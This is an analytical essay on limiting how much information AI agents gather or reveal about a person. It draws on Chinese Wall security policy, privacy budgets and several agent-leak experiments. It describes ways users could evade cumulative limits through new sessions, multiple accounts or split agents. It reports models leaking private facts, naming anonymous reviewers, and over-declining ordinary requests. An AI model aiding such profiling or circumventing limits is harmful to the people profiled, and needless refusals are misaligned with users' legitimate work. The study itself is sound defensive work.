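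Justice Kagan's questions in footnote 9 of *Chatrie*, about resetting an allowance and sharing it between investigators, have parallels for AI agents. An agent's count resets whenever a new session starts without the record of the last one. One person may also get a separate allowance for each account, or for each agent in a team. Even if nobody intends to avoid the limit, a planning agent may send one helper to the county's records and another to the running club's website, and neither helper collects enough to reach it. A limit on the total works only if some part of the system tracks what is collected across all sessions, accounts and agents.

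### Past access can limit future access

Computer security has had a rule of this kind since the 1980s. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a practice of financial firms whose analysts advise competing companies. The policy sorts confidential files by company and puts competitors in the same conflict class. An analyst may open the files of any one company in a class, but after that may not open those of its competitors.

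In their example, a new analyst may open the files of Bank A, Oil Company A or Oil Company B. Once she opens one oil company's files, she may no longer open the other's, but she may still open Bank A's, because a bank doesn't compete with an oil company. Her access depends on what she has already read, much as the mosaic theory makes the legal status of one observation depend on earlier ones.

A developer could put the month and price of a house purchase in one conflict class. A user who has learned the month could still ask for the woman's job title, but not for the price, that day or later, which would stop the request on Thursday.

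To apply the rule, the system has to record which files each user has opened. Brewer and Nash use a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. They warn against giving each running program its own row, because a user could then open both oil companies' files through different programs. For AI agents, the row would have to belong to the user, not to a session or to one agent in a team.

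Sandhu (1992), in *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, adds that each person must have exactly one identity in the system, or there is "little scope for enforcing aggregation policies". A bank can arrange this because it employs its analysts. A consumer AI service usually can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person unless it asks for identity documents, which means holding more personal data about all its users. Sandhu also points out that no computer system can stop two consultants from trading secrets by phone. Nor can it stop two people who use the same agent from sharing what they learn.

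Secrets can also leak through shared files. If one analyst copies an oil company's secrets into the bank's files, a colleague who advises the other oil company can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore restrict writing too, but their rule stops an analyst who has read two companies' files from writing anything. Sandhu would let her work for both companies but confine each program she runs to one company's files. That would suit a team of agents with shared notes, although the agent that writes the final report still has to read what the others found.

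*APPA* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, also uses a history that only grows. If a rule forbids a step once some earlier action has happened, nothing the agent does after that action can make the step permissible. Someone with authority, much like the reviewer in rule 8, has to issue a waiver for that one step.

The hardest part for a developer is deciding what belongs in each class. A firm knows which of its clients compete, but 100 facts about a person form 4,950 pairs, and few people could say in advance which pairs are dangerous. The rule is also too strict for larger combinations. If three facts are harmful only when all three are combined, a limit of one per class blocks the second fact even though any two of them are harmless together.

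### A budget for privacy losses

Differential privacy avoids listing combinations by counting every answer as a small loss of privacy. It adds random noise to each answer about a group's data, so that no answer depends much on any one person. An answer has a privacy loss of ε if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Under the composition rule, answers with losses ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ have a total loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. The data holder sets a budget and stops answering when the total reaches it.

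Suppose a clinic answers questions about its patients with a privacy loss of 0.25 per answer and a total budget of 1, so it stops after four answers. A neighbor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular woman is a patient, which means odds of 1 to 9. If other people's records reveal nothing about hers, one answer can multiply those odds by at most e^0.25, or about 1.28, which would raise the chance to 12.5 percent. Four answers can multiply them by at most e, or about 2.72, which would raise it to 23 percent. Twenty answers could raise it to as much as 94 percent.

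This budget is set for the data rather than for each person asking, so answers count against it whether they go to one account or four. That solves the identity problem of the Chinese Wall, but noise reduces accuracy. In one test in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), errors in assigning risk classes rose from 0.6 to 10.2 percent as the average total budget fell from 31.25 to 1.25.

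Researchers have started to adapt such budgets to AI assistants. In *AVEC* (2025), software on the user's device assigns a loss to each question before sending it to a remote model, and caps the total. A survey, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), calls the accounting an open problem for agents because a session can contain many queries and the budget has to cover them all.

A privacy budget suits the clinic because the clinic controls its data and can make its answers less exact. A research agent doesn't control the public pages it works from, and it can't usefully blur its answers, because a slightly wrong address is useless to an honest user and may send a dishonest one to a neighbor's door. The agent would always answer "number 12" if the woman lived there and never if she lived elsewhere, so the privacy loss, which compares those two probabilities, is infinite. The first exact fact therefore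 exceeds any finite budget. Even if the agent refuses to give the address, the user can still look it up on the county's website.

A developer could leave out the noise and withhold facts once an allowance runs out. *PlanTwin* (2026) tested this over 58 consecutive tasks, using software that controls what a remote planning model may learn about a user's data. Planning quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767 on average, but from 0.753 to 0.520 on coding, where several tasks used the same items. If all users shared one allowance for facts about the woman, the first stranger to ask could use it up and leave nothing for an employer with a good reason to ask. Giving each user a separate allowance would bring back the identity problem.

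### What an agent's searches give away

Most experiments on accumulated leaks study private information that an agent leaks while it works, rather than public information that it collects. The two cases pose a similar difficulty, because a single step may reveal little.

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to read a company's private documents and search the web. A second model plays an eavesdropper who sees only the agent's web searches, in order, and tries to infer the company's secrets. In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth of Lee's Market's online traffic in 2020, then includes the figure 15 percent in a search for something else. The eavesdropper can infer that the company's traffic grew by 15 percent.

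The researchers counted a task as leaking if the eavesdropper got at least one private fact fully or partly right. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| With an instruction to protect privacy | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| With all named entities removed from its searches | 42.5% | 3.8% |
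| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained for both, with named entities removed | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training only for success made the leaks worse, partly because the agent made nearly twice as many searches. The agent trained for both success and privacy also searched more than the original, but it named the company in only 17 percent of its searches, down from 43 percent. The privacy instruction cut leaks from 9.7 to 1.9 percent for Google's Gemma4-31B but had no effect on another model, StepFun-3.5-Flash.

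One comparison bears on the dispute between the sequential approach and the mosaic theory. When the researchers penalized the agent only for what each batch of searches revealed by itself, it leaked information in 15.1 percent of tasks. When they penalized it only for what a batch revealed in combination with other batches, it leaked in 14.5 percent. Using both penalties reduced leaks to 6.5 percent of tasks, with almost no change in success. Judging batches separately and judging them together each missed leaks that the other could catch. However, a batch could contain several searches, so the separate penalty already covered some combinations.

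The low figure somewhat understates the leakage. On 100 of the tasks, the usual eavesdropper found leaks in 7.3 percent, but Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3 percent and could tell what the agent was researching in 76 percent. On the other hand, the eavesdropper saw every search in a task, and a real one might see only some of them. The training was also limited to small models, and the documents came from only three companies.

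### Agents that each hold one piece

In *MosaicLeaks*, one agent made all the searches, so in principle it could keep track of them. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) divided the information among several agents. In one scenario, the first agent matches customer numbers to names, the second knows what each customer bought, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart.

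The researchers wrote 119 scenarios with both harmful and harmless combinations, gave the questioner a correct plan for what to ask, and tried six defenses. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful attempts that failed completely, then the percentage of harmless attempts that succeeded.

| What the agents use to decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own data | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
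| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| Also their own past queries | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| All of these, plus an estimate of what the questioner knows | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| List and own past queries, with repeated votes by one agent | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| List and everyone's past queries, with votes by all agents | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

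An agent's record of its own queries helped GPT-5 a great deal but did little for the two weaker models. Estimating what the questioner already knew blocked most harmful attempts but also many harmless requests. Patil and colleagues favor the last defense, in which the agents pool their records and any one of them can block an answer. For Gemini, it gives the best balance between blocking harmful attempts and allowing harmless requests. But this defense also adds voting, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit comes from the shared record. With Qwen and Gemini, repeated votes by a single agent blocked more harmful attempts than the pooled defense did. Pooling seems mainly to have let more harmless requests through.

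The agents in the stronger defenses also had a list of sensitive combinations, and nobody has such a list for the open web. They faced a single questioner, so the experiment did not test whether they could connect questions from several accounts.

Leaks also increased with the number of rounds in *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025), where agents with private information negotiated with one another. In *It Takes Two* (2026), one model's cumulative rate of privacy violations reached about 26 percent after 48 tasks, but special training kept it below 5 percent.

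### The record that a limit requires

A system can refuse to give the house price on Thursday only if it has a log showing that the same user learned the month on Monday. The log has to connect the user, the woman and the kind of fact he received. A company that wants to prevent profiling would therefore be keeping a partial profile of everyone its users ask about, including people who have never used its service. Jenkins and colleagues describe a similar paradox in holding AI agents accountable, since the logs that make errors traceable can themselves be a form of surveillance. They suggest layered logs, role-based access, and separate retention periods for routine data and for evidence that regulators need.

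A company could make the log less revealing by replacing the woman's name with a code and recording that the user received one item from the house-purchase class, without recording the month. But the code has to refer to the right woman, and if two women in the county share a name, the system needs an age, an employer or an address to tell them apart. An accurate log therefore depends on some of the facts that the limit is supposed to protect.

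The company also has to decide how long to keep the log. If it deletes entries after 30 days, a patient user can start again on day 31. Keeping them for years would let the company catch him, but it would also accumulate far more data about people who did not agree to this.

Police or litigants may demand the log too, as police demanded Google's location records. An AI company could store each user's log on the user's own device, as Google now does with Location History, but users would then control the evidence that they had exceeded the limit.

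Memory can also cause the disclosures that a limit is meant to prevent. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 artificial histories in which a sensitive fact can be inferred only by combining several sessions. For example, a user might mention the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another, and later come across a directory that links the code to a counseling program. They then gave the model an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list, and told it not to volunteer private facts.

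Without any history, the model never stated the full sensitive fact. It did so repeatedly in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases with six memory systems, and in 22.9 percent with the complete history. But without history the model also declined all or part of the request in 53 percent of its answers, compared with 4 percent with the complete history, so removing the memory is not a good solution. A filter can't reliably remove dangerous entries as they come in either, because the facts that will make them dangerous may not exist yet. This is a good reason to keep a log used for enforcing limits away from the agent that writes the answers.

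### Where could the check sit?

The check could be part of the model, the product built around it, the search service it uses, or a separate log that several systems share.

| Place | What it can take into account | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The current conversation and any saved memory | Other sessions, accounts and agents |
| Product | All sessions on an account and all the agents it runs | Other companies' products and models that people run themselves |
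| Search provider | Searches from many products | The agent's answers, what the model learned in training and often the user's identity |
| Shared outside log | Whatever the participating systems report | Systems that don't take part |

A check in the model is useful within one conversation, but it can't enforce a limit across sessions without access to earlier ones. A search provider could detect some profiling that no single product can, and Gurung and colleagues show how much it could infer from searches alone. But detecting profiling through such inferences would require the provider to examine everyone's searches more closely. It would also miss cases that involve no searches, such as Claude Fable 5.2 naming the writers of anonymous reviews.

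*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a small version of an outside log. Questions between agents pass through a separate layer, which blocks unauthorized ones and keeps the only lasting record. The agents can't read that record. The layer could count each agent's requests, but the answering agent couldn't, even if it kept notes, because it doesn't know which agent is asking. This design fits a single organization that runs all the agents. If competing AI companies shared such a log, it would show who had asked about whom across much of the industry. Kagan objected in *Chatrie* to police having access to that kind of database.

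The product is probably the best place for most developers to enforce a limit, because the company often stores its users' conversations already and can keep the log away from the model. The company could apply a Chinese Wall to a few kinds of facts that are clearly dangerous together, and delete the log entries after a fixed period. It would still miss a user who goes to another company for the second fact. A rule against ever revealing a home address needs no log, because the agent refuses in every session and for every account. But the rule can't stop a user from combining other facts to find the address himself.
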